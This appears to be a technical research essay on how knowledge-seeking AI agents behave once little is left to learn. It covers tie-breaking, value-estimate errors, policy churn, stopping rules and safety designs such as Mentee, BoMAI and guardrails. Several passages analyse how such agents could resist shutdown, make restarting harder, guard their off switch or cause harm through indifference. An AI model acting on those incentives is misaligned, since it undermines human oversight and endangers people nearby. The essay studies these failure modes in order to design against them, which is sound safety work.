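The argument that random actions rarely add up to a plan would fail if the agent chose goals at random instead. An agent that picks actions at random and takes one step per second needs about 3 million years on average to complete a particular sequence of 20 actions. If it draws from a list of 1,000 goals, one of which requires that sequence, and pursues each goal for 1,000 steps, the average wait is about twelve days. While pursuing most of the other goals, it would also again have reasons to avoid shutdown and remove obstacles.

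Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, suggest choosing the simplest of several policies with the same expected return. They count a policy as simpler when its actions carry less information about the agent's situation. This rule still leaves a tie for an agent with nothing left to learn, because that information is zero whenever the agent behaves the same way in every situation, whether it repeats one action forever or chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

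### How planning errors settle near-ties

When values are close but not equal, errors in computing them can decide the choice. Suppose no computed value is off by more than Λ. As *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) notes, such errors can change the preferred action only where the best action's value exceeds the runner-up's by at most 2Λ. In the worst case, the best action's computed value is Λ too low and the runner-up's is Λ too high. The values of a knowledge seeker's actions can't differ by more than its remaining value, so once that falls below 2Λ, errors can decide every choice it makes.

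*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) points out that even when the errors in an agent's value estimates average out to zero, they make its choices unstable if its two best actions are close in value.

The noisy sensor from the room with two closed boxes shows how this happens in a planner that estimates values by simulation. At even odds, a reading lowers the agent's entropy from 1 bit to 0.72 bits whichever box it indicates, so a single simulated reading gives the exact gain of 0.28 bits. When one box leads by five readings, a reading that confirms the lead lowers the entropy by about 0.008 bits, while a contrary one, which has a chance of about 1 in 5, raises it by about 0.026 bits. The true average gain is 0.0012 bits. If the planner simulates 100 readings and 24 or more are contrary, it will estimate that reading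 the sensor is worse than ignoring it.

| Lead of one box over the other | True gain from a reading (bits) | Chance that 100 simulated readings show a loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0% |
| 5 readings | 0.0012 | 19% |
| 10 readings | 0.000001 | 35% |

The variation between simulated readings shrinks as the agent learns, but the average gain shrinks faster. At a lead of ten readings, the standard deviation of a simulated gain is about 24 times its average.

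The choice between the two definitions of information gain matters here, though it makes no difference to an agent that computes values exactly. The table measures gain as the fall in entropy. If gain were measured as the divergence of the new belief from the old one, a simulated reading would never have a negative gain, so the planner would never rank the sensor below doing nothing.

The planner in Aslanides's simulation has a further weakness when values are small. At each step of a simulated future, it picks the action with the highest sum of two numbers. One is its current estimate of the action's value, divided by the largest total that the programmer expects. The other is a bonus for actions that the search has tried less often:

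C √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations so far, n is the number that tried this action, and C is a constant set by the programmer. Suppose the programmer allows for 1 bit per step over six steps and sets C to 1. After 600 simulations, spread evenly over five actions, the bonus is about 0.23. A gain of 0.28 bits enters the sum as 0.047, and a gain of 0.0012 bits enters it as 0.0002.

Aslanides warns that if the programmer overestimates the range of values, the value estimates shrink almost to zero and the search behaves as if C were very large. It then spreads its simulations over many short plans instead of following a few long ones. He raises this as a problem for the entropy-seeking Shannon agent, but it should affect any knowledge seeker late in life, because the values shrink while the range stays as the programmer set it, making the agent worse at long plans as it has less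 to gain from them.

### Policy churn in neural networks

Many reinforcement learners store their value estimates in a neural network, where an update based on a few situations can change the estimates for all the others. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often this changes the action an agent prefers. They trained two quite different agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari video games. At points during training, they compared copies of the network from before and after a single update, checking whether both ranked the same action highest in a sample of situations from the agent's past play.

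A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of situations for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2. More than 50 practitioners, including three of the inventors of the original DQN agent, estimated how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of situations, and their median answer was 1,000. At the DoubleDQN rate, an agent that makes 10 million updates changes its preferred action an average of about 900,000 times in each situation.

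Most of this change doesn't seem to improve the agent's play. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's scores had stopped rising and its play was arguably optimal, each update still changed its preferred action in about 5% of situations.

Schaul and his co-authors found that most switches were not between equivalent actions, even though several joystick moves often do the same thing. Small gaps between values explained more of the churn than equivalent actions did. An algorithm that widens the gaps, by lowering the estimates for all but the best action, reduced churn substantially. Churn also dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear model. They concluded that the most likely cause is the combination of noisy updates and a network in which each update can affect every estimate.

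A follow-up, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), describes how unintended changes in the value estimates alter the agent's policy, and how the altered policy then affects the next round of estimates.

These experiments used reward seekers, so applying their results to a knowledge seeker is an inference, but churn should get worse late in a knowledge seeker's life. Schaul and colleagues define a policy's null space as the set of policies with the same value, and suggest that a large null space lets an agent keep changing its policy without performing worse. When a knowledge seeker has nothing left to learn, all policies have the same value, so the null space contains every policy.

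They also found that churn makes agents explore. DoubleDQN often learned well without any deliberately random actions, but its performance usually collapsed when they removed most of the churn as well. They expected churn to make an agent try mostly actions it considers nearly as good as the best, which could be useful in games where some actions are deadly. A finished knowledge seeker would not have this protection, because it values a deadly action as highly as any other.

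### Rescaling a shrinking bonus

Some designs make small gains look large. Programmers often give a reward seeker a curiosity bonus and divide the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation to keep its scale steady across games. Suppose an agent gains g bits on half of its steps and nothing on the others. The standard deviation is g/2, so after the division every gain counts as 2, whether g is 0.28 bits or a millionth of a bit.

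The division doesn't change the choices of a strict maximizer that values only information, but it matters if the agent's score includes something else. Suppose each trip to a sensor lowers the score by 0.05 because it uses battery power. Without the division, the agent stops making the trip once it expects to gain less than 0.05 bits there. With the division, it weighs a gain of 2 against a penalty of 0.05 and never stops.

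The division enlarges errors as much as real information. If a neural network estimates the gain and its errors are larger than the gain that remains, those errors will drive the agent's choices as strongly as real information once did.

The effect depends on how far back the running estimate reaches. If the agent gained 1 bit at each of its first 100 steps and almost nothing at the next 9,900, the standard deviation over its whole life is about 0.1, so a gain of a millionth of a bit counts as only 0.00001. An estimate that covered only the most recent steps would leave out the early gains. Programmers usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The bonus then eventually fades, but with a constant of 10⁻⁸ it starts to fade only when the gains are about that small.

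### Soft rules and habits

A strict maximizer ignores the size of a difference in value, but an agent can also follow a soft rule, under which a larger difference has a larger effect. One common rule starts from a reference policy, which gives each action a probability π₀(a), and penalizes the agent for departing from it. The agent maximizes its expected value minus λ times the divergence of its own action probabilities from the reference, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The solution is

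π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(value of a / λ)

Suppose the reference policy assigns probability 0.9 to resting and 0.1 to reading the sensor, the penalty weight is 0.1, and reading the sensor is worth 0.01 bits more than resting. The rule multiplies the sensor's probability by exp(0.01/0.1), or about 1.105. After rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1, the agent rests with probability 0.89 and reads the sensor with probability 0.11, whereas a strict maximizer would read the sensor every time.

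| Advantage of reading the sensor (bits) | Probability of resting | Probability of reading the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |

Early on, when a reading is worth a large fraction of a bit, this agent behaves much like a strict maximizer. As the gains shrink, its action probabilities return to those of the reference. If all action values are within ε of each other, each action's probability is within a factor of exp(ε/λ) of its reference probability.

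Leftover information therefore affects such an agent's choices much less. If the reference pulls the lever once in a million steps, and pulling it would yield a millionth of a bit, the agent pulls it only about 0.001% more often than the reference does. If the reference never pulls the lever, neither does the agent, however much it could learn. But the safety of a soft rule depends on its reference. If the reference gives every action the same probability, the agent ends up acting at random.

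Soft rules also make behavior more stable. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) notes that an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can change its policy abruptly after an update and end up in very different situations, whereas a probabilistic policy can change smoothly. If the sensor's advantage rises from −0.0001 to 0.0001 bits, a strict maximizer goes from never reading the sensor to always reading it, while the soft agent reads it about 0.02 percentage points more often.

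The reference can also be the agent's own earlier behavior. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) considers an agent that knows its value estimates are noisy and uses its current policy as a prior, because that policy contains what the agent has learned so far. If the true differences in value between actions are typically of size τ and the errors are of size σ, then by Bayes' rule the agent should multiply each estimated difference by τ²/(τ² + σ²). With differences of about 0.01 bits and errors of about 0.1 bits, this factor is about 0.01. A knowledge seeker that corrected for its errors in this way would give its estimates less and less weight as it ran out of things to learn, and would mostly keep following its current policy.

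Still and Precup derive the same formula by penalizing complex policies. Their reference is the average frequency with which the agent takes each action. They write that as the penalty weight goes to zero, each of N actions tied for the highest value gets a probability of 1/N. Their formula seems to imply this only if the agent takes those actions equally often on average. Otherwise, the tied actions share the probability in proportion to their average frequencies.

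These habits can result from early choices made by chance. Suppose an agent with two tied actions counts how often it has taken each, starting both counts at one, and chooses in proportion to the counts. Whichever action it takes first becomes more likely the next time. In the long run the agent settles on a stable mixture of the two, but at the outset every mixture is equally likely, from almost all of one action to almost all of the other.

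Active inference, a theory of behavior from neuroscience, includes a similar mechanism. An active inference agent compares whole plans by how much information they should yield and how well the expected observations match its preferences, and gives better plans a higher probability. Collis, Kinghorn and Buckley (2023), in *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference*, simulated such an agent, which moves between two rooms and picks up tools to reach a reward. It had four possible actions and planned four steps ahead, so it compared 256 plans. When they gave it a perfect model of its surroundings, every plan had an information gain of zero, and only its preference for the reward distinguished them. For one location of the reward, two plans were equally good, and the agent sometimes used one and sometimes the other.

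If the agent had no preference for the reward, all 256 plans would have been equally good and it would have chosen among them at random. Many active inference models also include a habit term, which gives each plan a prior probability. The agent chooses a plan with probability proportional to this prior multiplied by an exponential function of the plan's value. This is the soft rule with habit as the reference. When all plans have the same value, their probabilities depend only on habit.

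### Whether arbitrary differences favor power

If accidents determine what the agent does, they might still lead it toward dangerous actions more often than not. This could happen because, according to a theorem by Turner and colleagues, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

One measure of an agent's power in a state is how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. From a state it can never leave, the agent can expect 1/2. If it can choose between two states to settle in, it can expect the higher of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average, and with n states to choose from it can expect n/(n + 1). More options are better on average because the agent can pick the best of them.

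This implies nothing about a knowledge seeker that has finished learning. Every outcome gives it the same reward, so having a hundred to choose from is no better than having one. Turner and his co-authors count an action as optimal if at least one optimal policy takes it, so by their definition every action available to such an agent is optimal, including shutting itself down.

The theorem would matter if the objective were only almost flat. Suppose an error in the program that computes information gain adds a fixed random amount, between zero and a millionth of a bit, to the gain in each state. If the agent plans far ahead and values its average gain per step, it will head for the state with the largest added amount and stay there. A strict maximizer will do this however small the amounts are. Shutdown is the best place to settle only if it has the largest added amount, so the agent will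 usually have a reason to resist shutdown, as most reward seekers do. An agent that followed a soft rule would largely ignore differences of this size.

Such errors could arise in a neural network that estimates how much the agent will learn in each state, if the network itself has stopped learning. Its mistakes would then be permanent, and a planner that relied on it would add them up over future steps as if they were real gains. If the errors were instead in the final action values, and the agent simply took the action with the highest value, it would have an arbitrary favorite action in each situation but no plan connecting them. It would be like the agent in the maze that had one fixed action for each tile and soon went around in circles.

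The theorem doesn't cover errors that the program draws afresh at every step. Their average is the same in every state, so they give the agent no reason to travel to one state instead of another. A network that is still learning falls between this case and one where the errors are fixed. If each update changes 5% of the preferred actions, and every situation is equally likely to change, about half will have changed at least once after 14 updates. DoubleDQN updates once every 16 frames. At 60 frames per second, 14 updates take less than 4 seconds, so these preferences are a poor basis for a long plan.

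Even fresh errors can favor open options, because many agents judge a state by the highest of their estimates for the actions available there. The highest of many random errors is usually larger than the highest of a few. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the highest of 100 averages about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, while a single error averages zero. An agent choosing between a shutdown state with one action and a room with 100 would therefore tend to choose the room, even though it could learn nothing in either. Programmers call this overestimation bias, and the "double" in DoubleDQN refers to a method for reducing it.

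Turner and his co-authors proved their result for optimal policies and left extending it to trained agents for later work. A trained network's errors are unlikely to be independent from state to state, because the network tends to make similar mistakes in similar situations. For example, the agent would explore if the network overestimated how much it would learn in unfamiliar places, or stay in familiar places if the network overestimated the gain there.

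### Language models without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) provides some indirect evidence about what a trained agent does when nobody gives it a goal. Szeider ran six large language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each, with a prompt telling them they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and a model's final output in one cycle became part of its input for the next. The models could store notes and message a human operator, but could not otherwise act on the outside world.

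None of the 18 runs looked like a random walk. In seven, the model set itself a project and worked through it. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 began with the behavior of ant colonies, then invented a routing algorithm in which simulated ants mark paths to avoid, and finished by looking for bugs in its own code, which it could not run. In four runs the model designed experiments on itself, such as predicting its own next action. In the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

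The pattern depended on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy, while Grok 4 did something different each time. If the patterns had been assigned to runs at random in the same proportions, at least three of the six models would have shown the same pattern in every run only about 3% of the time. Szeider thinks the most plausible explanation is that the models reproduce patterns from the human-written text they were trained on. He also reports that no model asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session, although ten cycles with such limited tools gave them little opportunity.

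The prompt described each model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that had to choose what to explore, which left little room for doing nothing. Szeider also used settings that make a model's output less random, which could have made repeated runs more alike. The settings can't fully explain any similarity between runs, because Grok 4 ran with the least random setting and still varied the most.

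These models were not knowledge-seeking agents. They were not calculating how much they could learn from each action and then breaking a tie, and they had plenty left to learn. A language model produces text according to probabilities it learned in training. Without a task, it resembles an agent with a soft rule and a flat objective, so only the reference policy guides its choices. A knowledge seeker that used such a model as its reference would probably take up similar projects and essays late in its life, but one that broke ties with a random number generator would not.

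## Proposals for settling the end in advance

Leike writes in his thesis that when several actions tie for the highest value, how the agent breaks the tie "is irrelevant and can be arbitrary." This is true for the agent's own goal, because tied actions serve it equally well. A designer can therefore choose how to break ties without making the agent any worse at learning. On this view, a knowledge seeker with almost nothing left to learn is neither inherently safe nor inherently dangerous, because whoever writes the program determines what the agent will do, whether or not they think about it.

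Such a proposal has to handle both exact ties and cases where a little information is left to gain, such as the lever that floods the room and would settle a doubt worth a millionth of a bit. A rule that handles one case can fail completely in the other.

### Stopping at a set level of uncertainty

Statisticians dealt with the end of learning long before anyone defined a knowledge-seeking agent. Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) applied Shannon's information theory to the design of experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Lindley suggested scoring an experiment by the information in the posterior, which is minus its entropy, and the best experiment has the highest expected score. KL-KSA would make the same choice if it looked only one experiment ahead.

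DeGroot (1962) analyzed the rule of experimenting until uncertainty falls to a level fixed in advance in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*. He notes that Lindley had already studied this rule with entropy as the measure of uncertainty. If that level were 0.01 bits, an agent with the noisy sensor would stop once one box led by six readings, because its entropy would then be about 0.003 bits.

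The rule avoids the endless recounting of Bostrom's paperclip maker, which can never be certain that a million paperclips exist. The agent's entropy depends only on its own beliefs, so if its arithmetic is reliable, it can tell exactly when it has reached the level set in advance.

A rule that stops the agent when the entropy of its beliefs falls below a set level may never stop it. If a prize is in one of two boxes that nobody can open, entropy stays at 1 bit and the agent keeps going. A better rule stops the agent when the value it can still gain falls below a set amount. In this example that value is zero, so the agent stops.

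DeGroot also points out that how an experimenter measures uncertainty would typically depend on what they want the knowledge for. This gives a designer another way to make the end come sooner. An agent that counted only its uncertainty about the prize would place no value on finding out whether the lever still works, so the lever would yield no leftover information. The agent would still reach an exact tie once it had found the prize, and sooner than an agent that was curious about everything.

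### Stopping when the next experiment costs too much

Experimenters also stop when further experiments are not worth the resources they use. The simplest version of this rule compares the resources needed for the next experiment with the information expected from it, but this can make an agent stop too early. Suppose that opening one of the sixteen boxes uses resources worth 0.4 bits. The first opening is expected to yield only 0.34 bits, so the agent would not open any boxes. Yet a full search yields 4 bits and takes 8.4 openings on average, which use resources worth about 3.4 bits, so it is worth doing.

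Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, criticize fixed thresholds for the same shortsightedness. They prove that, for any given way of choosing experiments, stopping is optimal exactly when it is worth at least as much as continuing, where the value of continuing includes everything later experiments could reveal.

In one test problem, an experimenter estimates an unknown number from up to four noisy measurements. The first measurement yields 2.2 nats of information, and the next three yield about 0.34, 0.20 and 0.14. The experimenter should take only one measurement if the penalty for each is 0.5 nats, two if it is 0.25 nats, and all four if there is no penalty.

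A pure knowledge seeker values only information, so experimenting has no downside for it, and Cheng and Huan's rule would have it continue for as long as there was anything left to learn. The rule does settle exact ties, because the agent stops when the values of stopping and continuing are equal. Without a penalty for experimenting, however, the rule would let the agent flood the room to gain a millionth of a bit.

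A program that learns when to stop may also get it wrong. Cheng and Huan trained neural networks to choose both the experiments and the stopping point, and found that a network can get stuck stopping early. Poor experiments at the start of training yield little information, so the network underestimates what later experiments would yield and stops before getting results that would correct the estimate. They reduced the problem by overriding the decision to stop during the early part of training. Small errors could also shift the stopping point when neighboring ones were almost equally good. With a penalty of 0.25 nats per measurement, for example, taking a third measurement scores only about 0.05 nats lower than stopping after two.

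In Cheng and Huan's model, stopping leads to a final state in which no more decisions arise, as when a statistician finishes an experiment. An agent that runs continuously has no such state unless a designer provides one, so the instruction to stop has to specify what the agent does next, such as standing still or switching itself off.

The designer must also decide whether the agent can start again. If it keeps receiving sensor readings while stopped, any that contradict its conclusion may push its uncertainty back above the set level. An agent that can't restart will never correct a mistaken conclusion, but allowing a restart only postpones the question of what the agent will do next.

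### What a cost per action leaves open

A designer could build a penalty for acting into the agent's goal. Suppose the agent's score is its information gain minus 0.001 bits for every action except standing still. Once it has found the prize, standing still scores zero and anything else scores −0.001, so there is no longer a tie. Pulling the lever with a millionth of a bit behind it scores −0.000999, so the agent doesn't pull it. More generally, the agent stands still once the information left to gain is less than the penalty for one action.

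An optimal agent tends to save its irreversible experiments for last, as in the one-way door example, and such an experiment may yield a whole bit of information. A penalty of 0.001 bits won't prevent it, and a penalty large enough to prevent it would also prevent harmless experiments that yield as much.

The penalty also has to differ between idleness and activity. If standing still is penalized as much as every other action, all the ties return. If the designer penalizes electricity use instead, some ways of being idle will have smaller penalties than others, and the agent will look for the smallest. Suppose a robot has finished learning while holding a steel beam above its head. The penalty is 0.0001 bits per step for holding the beam and 0.001 bits once for dropping it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for holding it forever is 0.01 bits, so the robot drops the beam,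 even if someone is standing underneath.

Shutdown may carry the lowest penalty of any state. If the penalty for standby power is 0.0001 bits per step, the same agent would take up to ten actions, each with a penalty of 0.001 bits, to reach its off switch. It would do this because it prefers being off, though it might look obedient. If it expected people to restart it, it would have a reason to make restarting harder.

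A penalty for each action is based on the agent's effort, not on everyone else's losses. An agent that was indifferent between stepping over a cable and walking through it now has a reason to take whichever route is shorter.

### Handing over to another goal

Another approach gives the agent a second goal, usually reward, and has it search for information less as there is less to find. Four published designs work this way. BayesExp and the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq) choose their own exploratory actions, while Mentee and Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) let a mentor choose them.

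| Agent | When it explores | What its designers guarantee | What decides its other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | When the remaining value exceeds a shrinking threshold | Its average performance approaches the best possible | Expected reward |
| Inq | With a probability that rises with expected gain | Its performance itself approaches the best possible | Expected reward |
| Mentee | As Inq, but a mentor acts | It eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor | Expected reward |
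| BoMAI | As Mentee, for whole episodes | As Mentee, and it probably ends up with no ambitions outside its room | Expected reward in the current episode |

All four guarantees assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers possible.

Aslanides and colleagues explain that BayesExp follows KL-KSA's policy for one effective horizon each time the value of what is left to learn exceeds a threshold. When nothing is left to learn, the agent never explores and chooses its actions based on reward.

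A threshold that falls toward zero only delays the exploration of small uncertainties. If the threshold at step t is 1/t bits, an agent whose only remaining doubt is the lever will ignore it for a million steps, then begin a burst of exploration and pull it. With a threshold fixed at 0.0001 bits, the agent would ignore the lever forever, but the designer would lose the guarantee that the agent approaches the best possible performance in every environment. Aslanides notes that this guarantee requires the agent to explore infinitely often.

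Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq, the agent that explores by following expeditions, has the stronger guarantee, provided it does not become ever more farsighted as it ages. No deterministic agent can have such a guarantee. Inq can because it decides at random whether to explore, so its probability of exploring can fall to zero while it still explores infinitely often. It also decides at every step whether to continue an expedition, so completing a ten-step plan requires ten separate decisions to explore. Otherwise, long expeditions would keep interrupting its pursuit of reward.

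With an exploration constant of 1, Inq's one-step expeditions alone would make it pull the lever at least once every million steps on average. Longer expeditions shorten the wait. The amount left to learn affects how soon Inq pulls the lever, but not whether it does.

The theorem about destruction and incapacitation that Cohen and colleagues proved covers both BayesExp and Inq, and they designed Mentee in response.

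Mentee defers to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more, either about the environment or about how the mentor behaves. It never chooses an exploratory action itself. If it is uncertain only about the lever, it defers slightly more often, and the mentor can always decline to pull the lever. This improves on KL-KSA, BayesExp and Inq, for which the more they expect to learn from pulling the lever, the stronger their reason to pull it.

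Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10 by 10 gridworld in which each tile had a 1 in 5 chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than BayesExp, Inq, a Thompson sampling agent and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor on only about 7% of steps. The other learners explored until they fell into traps. The test favors Mentee, because the other learners did not have access to the mentor's knowledge of the traps.

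Mentee's policy maximizes reward and breaks ties arbitrarily. Its designers write that "There is no guarantee of the agent's safety on the whole", because it could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if its beliefs generalize badly. Safety would be even less assured for a pure knowledge seeker. If a designer removed the reward and kept the rest, every action would be tied whenever the mentor was not in control. The mentor would be in control less often as the agent learned, so more of the agent's choices would be arbitrary. Mentee's method makes it much safer to pursue the little that is left to learn, but it does not change how exact ties are broken.

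*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, an agent that works in episodes. It shares a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the text it prints and gives it rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the remaining steps earn nothing. BoMAI maximizes only the current episode's reward, so it gains nothing by influencing the outside world. At the start of each episode, it may hand control to a human mentor, with a probability proportional to the expected information gain. If the constant of proportionality were 1, an expected gain of a millionth of a bit would bring in the mentor once in a million episodes on average.

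Cohen and colleagues also had to keep BoMAI from mistakenly believing that its reward depends on what happens to the computer's memory after the operator leaves. They therefore gave it a prior that penalizes models that need a lot of memory to simulate an episode. They assume that modeling the outside world always takes extra memory. If so, a severe enough penalty makes it almost certain that BoMAI will eventually stop using models that include the outside world.

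BoMAI therefore has no reason to seek power outside the room. It has no reason to avoid causing harm there either, so it is indifferent to the outside world, much as a finished knowledge seeker is indifferent to everything. Its printed answers can still affect that world once the operator leaves. Suppose two answers would earn full marks from the operator, but one would lead to an accident a week later. BoMAI values them equally, and its designers say it breaks ties arbitrarily.

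Reward also gives the agent back a lasting reason to avoid shutdown. BoMAI's short episodes weaken this reason, but BayesExp, Inq and Mentee don't have that protection.

### A second objective for ties

A designer could instead keep information as the main goal and add a second objective to break ties. In the simplest version, strict priority, the agent compares its options by expected information and consults the second objective only when they are exactly equal. If the second objective is to do nothing, the agent in the room with sixteen boxes finds the prize and then stands still, as the designer intended.

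Strict priority fails whenever anything is left to learn. If pulling the lever is worth a millionth of a bit and standing still is worth nothing, the options aren't tied, so the second objective doesn't affect the choice. In environments where the agent can never be completely certain, exact ties may never occur, and the second objective would then have no effect.

The natural repair is to add a tolerance, so that the agent treats any action within, say, 0.0001 bits of the best one as equally good and lets the second objective choose among them. With this change, the agent leaves the lever alone. But small losses can add up, as they did for the planner that rested one step at a time and never tossed its coin again. Suppose the agent has 100,000 steps left and a library of 100,000 pages, each worth 0.00005 bits and each taking one step to read. Spending a step on something else loses one page,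 which is always within the tolerance, so the agent can do this at every step and lose all 5 bits.

Discounting limits the damage. If the agent gives up at most δ at each step, its discounted loss over its whole life is at most

δ / (1 − γ)

which is 0.01 bits for δ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99. An agent that doesn't discount has no such protection.

A tolerance for each step can lose too much information, so the designer could instead apply the tolerance to the agent's whole life, letting it give up 0.0001 bits in total. The agent would then read nearly all of the library. But if there were 1,000 harmful experiments worth a millionth of a bit each, it could skip only 100 of them and would still run the other 900.

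Neither version stops a harmful experiment that is worth a whole bit. A soft choice rule whose reference policy is to rest has the same limitation, unless the reference policy gives the harmful action zero probability. To stop large harmful experiments, the designer has to put the restriction first. One safe exploration method that Cohen and colleagues review limits the agent to actions that will probably let it return to its current state. A knowledge seeker that chose the most informative of those actions would leave both the lever and the one-way door alone, however much it could learn from them. But it would never learn what was behind the door, even if going through was harmless.

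### What the second objective should be

Once the agent has finished learning, only its second objective guides it. A strict maximizer will pursue that objective fully, with whatever tools and influence it has left from its years of learning, so a badly chosen one could be worse than breaking ties at random.

Inaction is the hardest objective to take too far, because an agent whose only goal is to do nothing needs no resources and has no reason to control anyone. But an inactive agent leaves tasks unfinished, such as safely shutting down a laboratory furnace.

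Reversibility works better in the furnace case. An agent that tries to prevent changes to its surroundings that it can't undo would shut the furnace down, because a fire would do permanent damage. But it would also have a reason to stop people from demolishing a wall. Its own shutdown would count as irreversible too, since it can't switch itself back on, so a designer who wanted it to accept shutdown would have to make an exception.

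An agent with a low-impact objective tries to change the world as little as possible, and its behavior depends on the baseline the designer chooses for measuring change. If the baseline is a world in which the agent does nothing from now on, the burning furnace counts as no impact, because it would burn anyway. If the baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on, the agent has to put out the fire, but it might also demolish a bridge it built during its research, even though people now cross it every day.

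The wording also matters for an objective of accepting shutdown, which seems the most direct safeguard. If the objective only forbids the agent to resist when someone presses the switch, the agent can still let the switch decay, as with the indifferent agent in *Corrigibility*. If the objective rewards being off, the agent has a reason to switch itself off or alarm people into doing it. If the objective is to keep the switch working, the agent would repair a loose cable, but it might also guard the switch against people who wanted to replace it.

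These objectives can be combined, but some of them conflict. An agent told to do nothing would leave a furnace burning, while one told to keep its effects reversible would turn it off. Accepting shutdown also conflicts with reversibility, because the agent can't undo its own shutdown. A workable combination might have the agent put its equipment into a safe state, using a procedure that people have checked, and then take no further action. Someone would have to foresee what equipment the agent will have by then.

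### Separating knowledge from action

A more radical proposal is to build a system that learns about the world without acting in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, calls such a system Scientist AI. One component would develop theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would explicitly track their uncertainty to avoid overconfident predictions. The paper proposes using the system to help human researchers, including those who work on AI safety, and as a guardrail against AI agents that others build despite the risks.

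The proposal avoids the problem of ties because the system only answers questions and never has to choose an action. A knowledge seeker's beliefs determine exactly what it should predict, even late in its life, but they leave its actions open. If someone asks a finished learner which box holds the prize or what the lever does, its beliefs determine a single answer.

But a system that never acts can learn only from the data it receives. If nobody opens a box, the location of the prize remains uncertain by 4 bits forever, however well the system reasons. Somebody has to choose the experiments, and researchers could ask the system which one would teach them the most. A system that answered correctly would give the same ranking as KL-KSA. Late in the research, it would rank the lever above doing nothing by a millionth of a bit. If the researchers always carried out the top-ranked option, they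 and the system together would behave like a knowledge-seeking agent. The arrangement is safer only because the researchers can refuse, or decide that they have learned enough.

The system could act as a guardrail for an agent that does choose its own experiments. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. The estimate doesn't depend on how much the agent would learn, so the guardrail would work whether the action was worth a millionth of a bit or ten bits. It would therefore stop the large irreversible experiments that penalties and tolerances allow.

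Explicit uncertainty is important for this use. Suppose the evidence favors, by 99 to 1, the hypothesis that a lever is disconnected over the hypothesis that pulling it causes a flood. A guardrail that relied only on the most probable hypothesis, as BoMAI does when it plans, would classify the lever as safe. A guardrail that averaged over both hypotheses would calculate a 1% chance of a flood and could block the lever. Neither guardrail would help if the system's hypotheses didn't include the one under which an action was dangerous.

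A limit on each action's risk also lets small risks accumulate. If the guardrail blocked every action with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, an agent could still take 5,000 actions that each had a 1 in 2,000 chance, and it would have only about an 8% chance of causing no serious harm. To prevent this, the guardrail would have to keep a running total of the risk and stop the agent when the total reached a limit.

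For an agent that has finished learning, the guardrail would only remove the lever from the list of tied actions. The tie-breaking rule would still choose among the rest. The guardrail would miss harm caused by doing nothing unless it assessed standing still like any other action. If it did, and the furnace were lit, it would have to reject standing still and allow only the steps that shut the furnace down.
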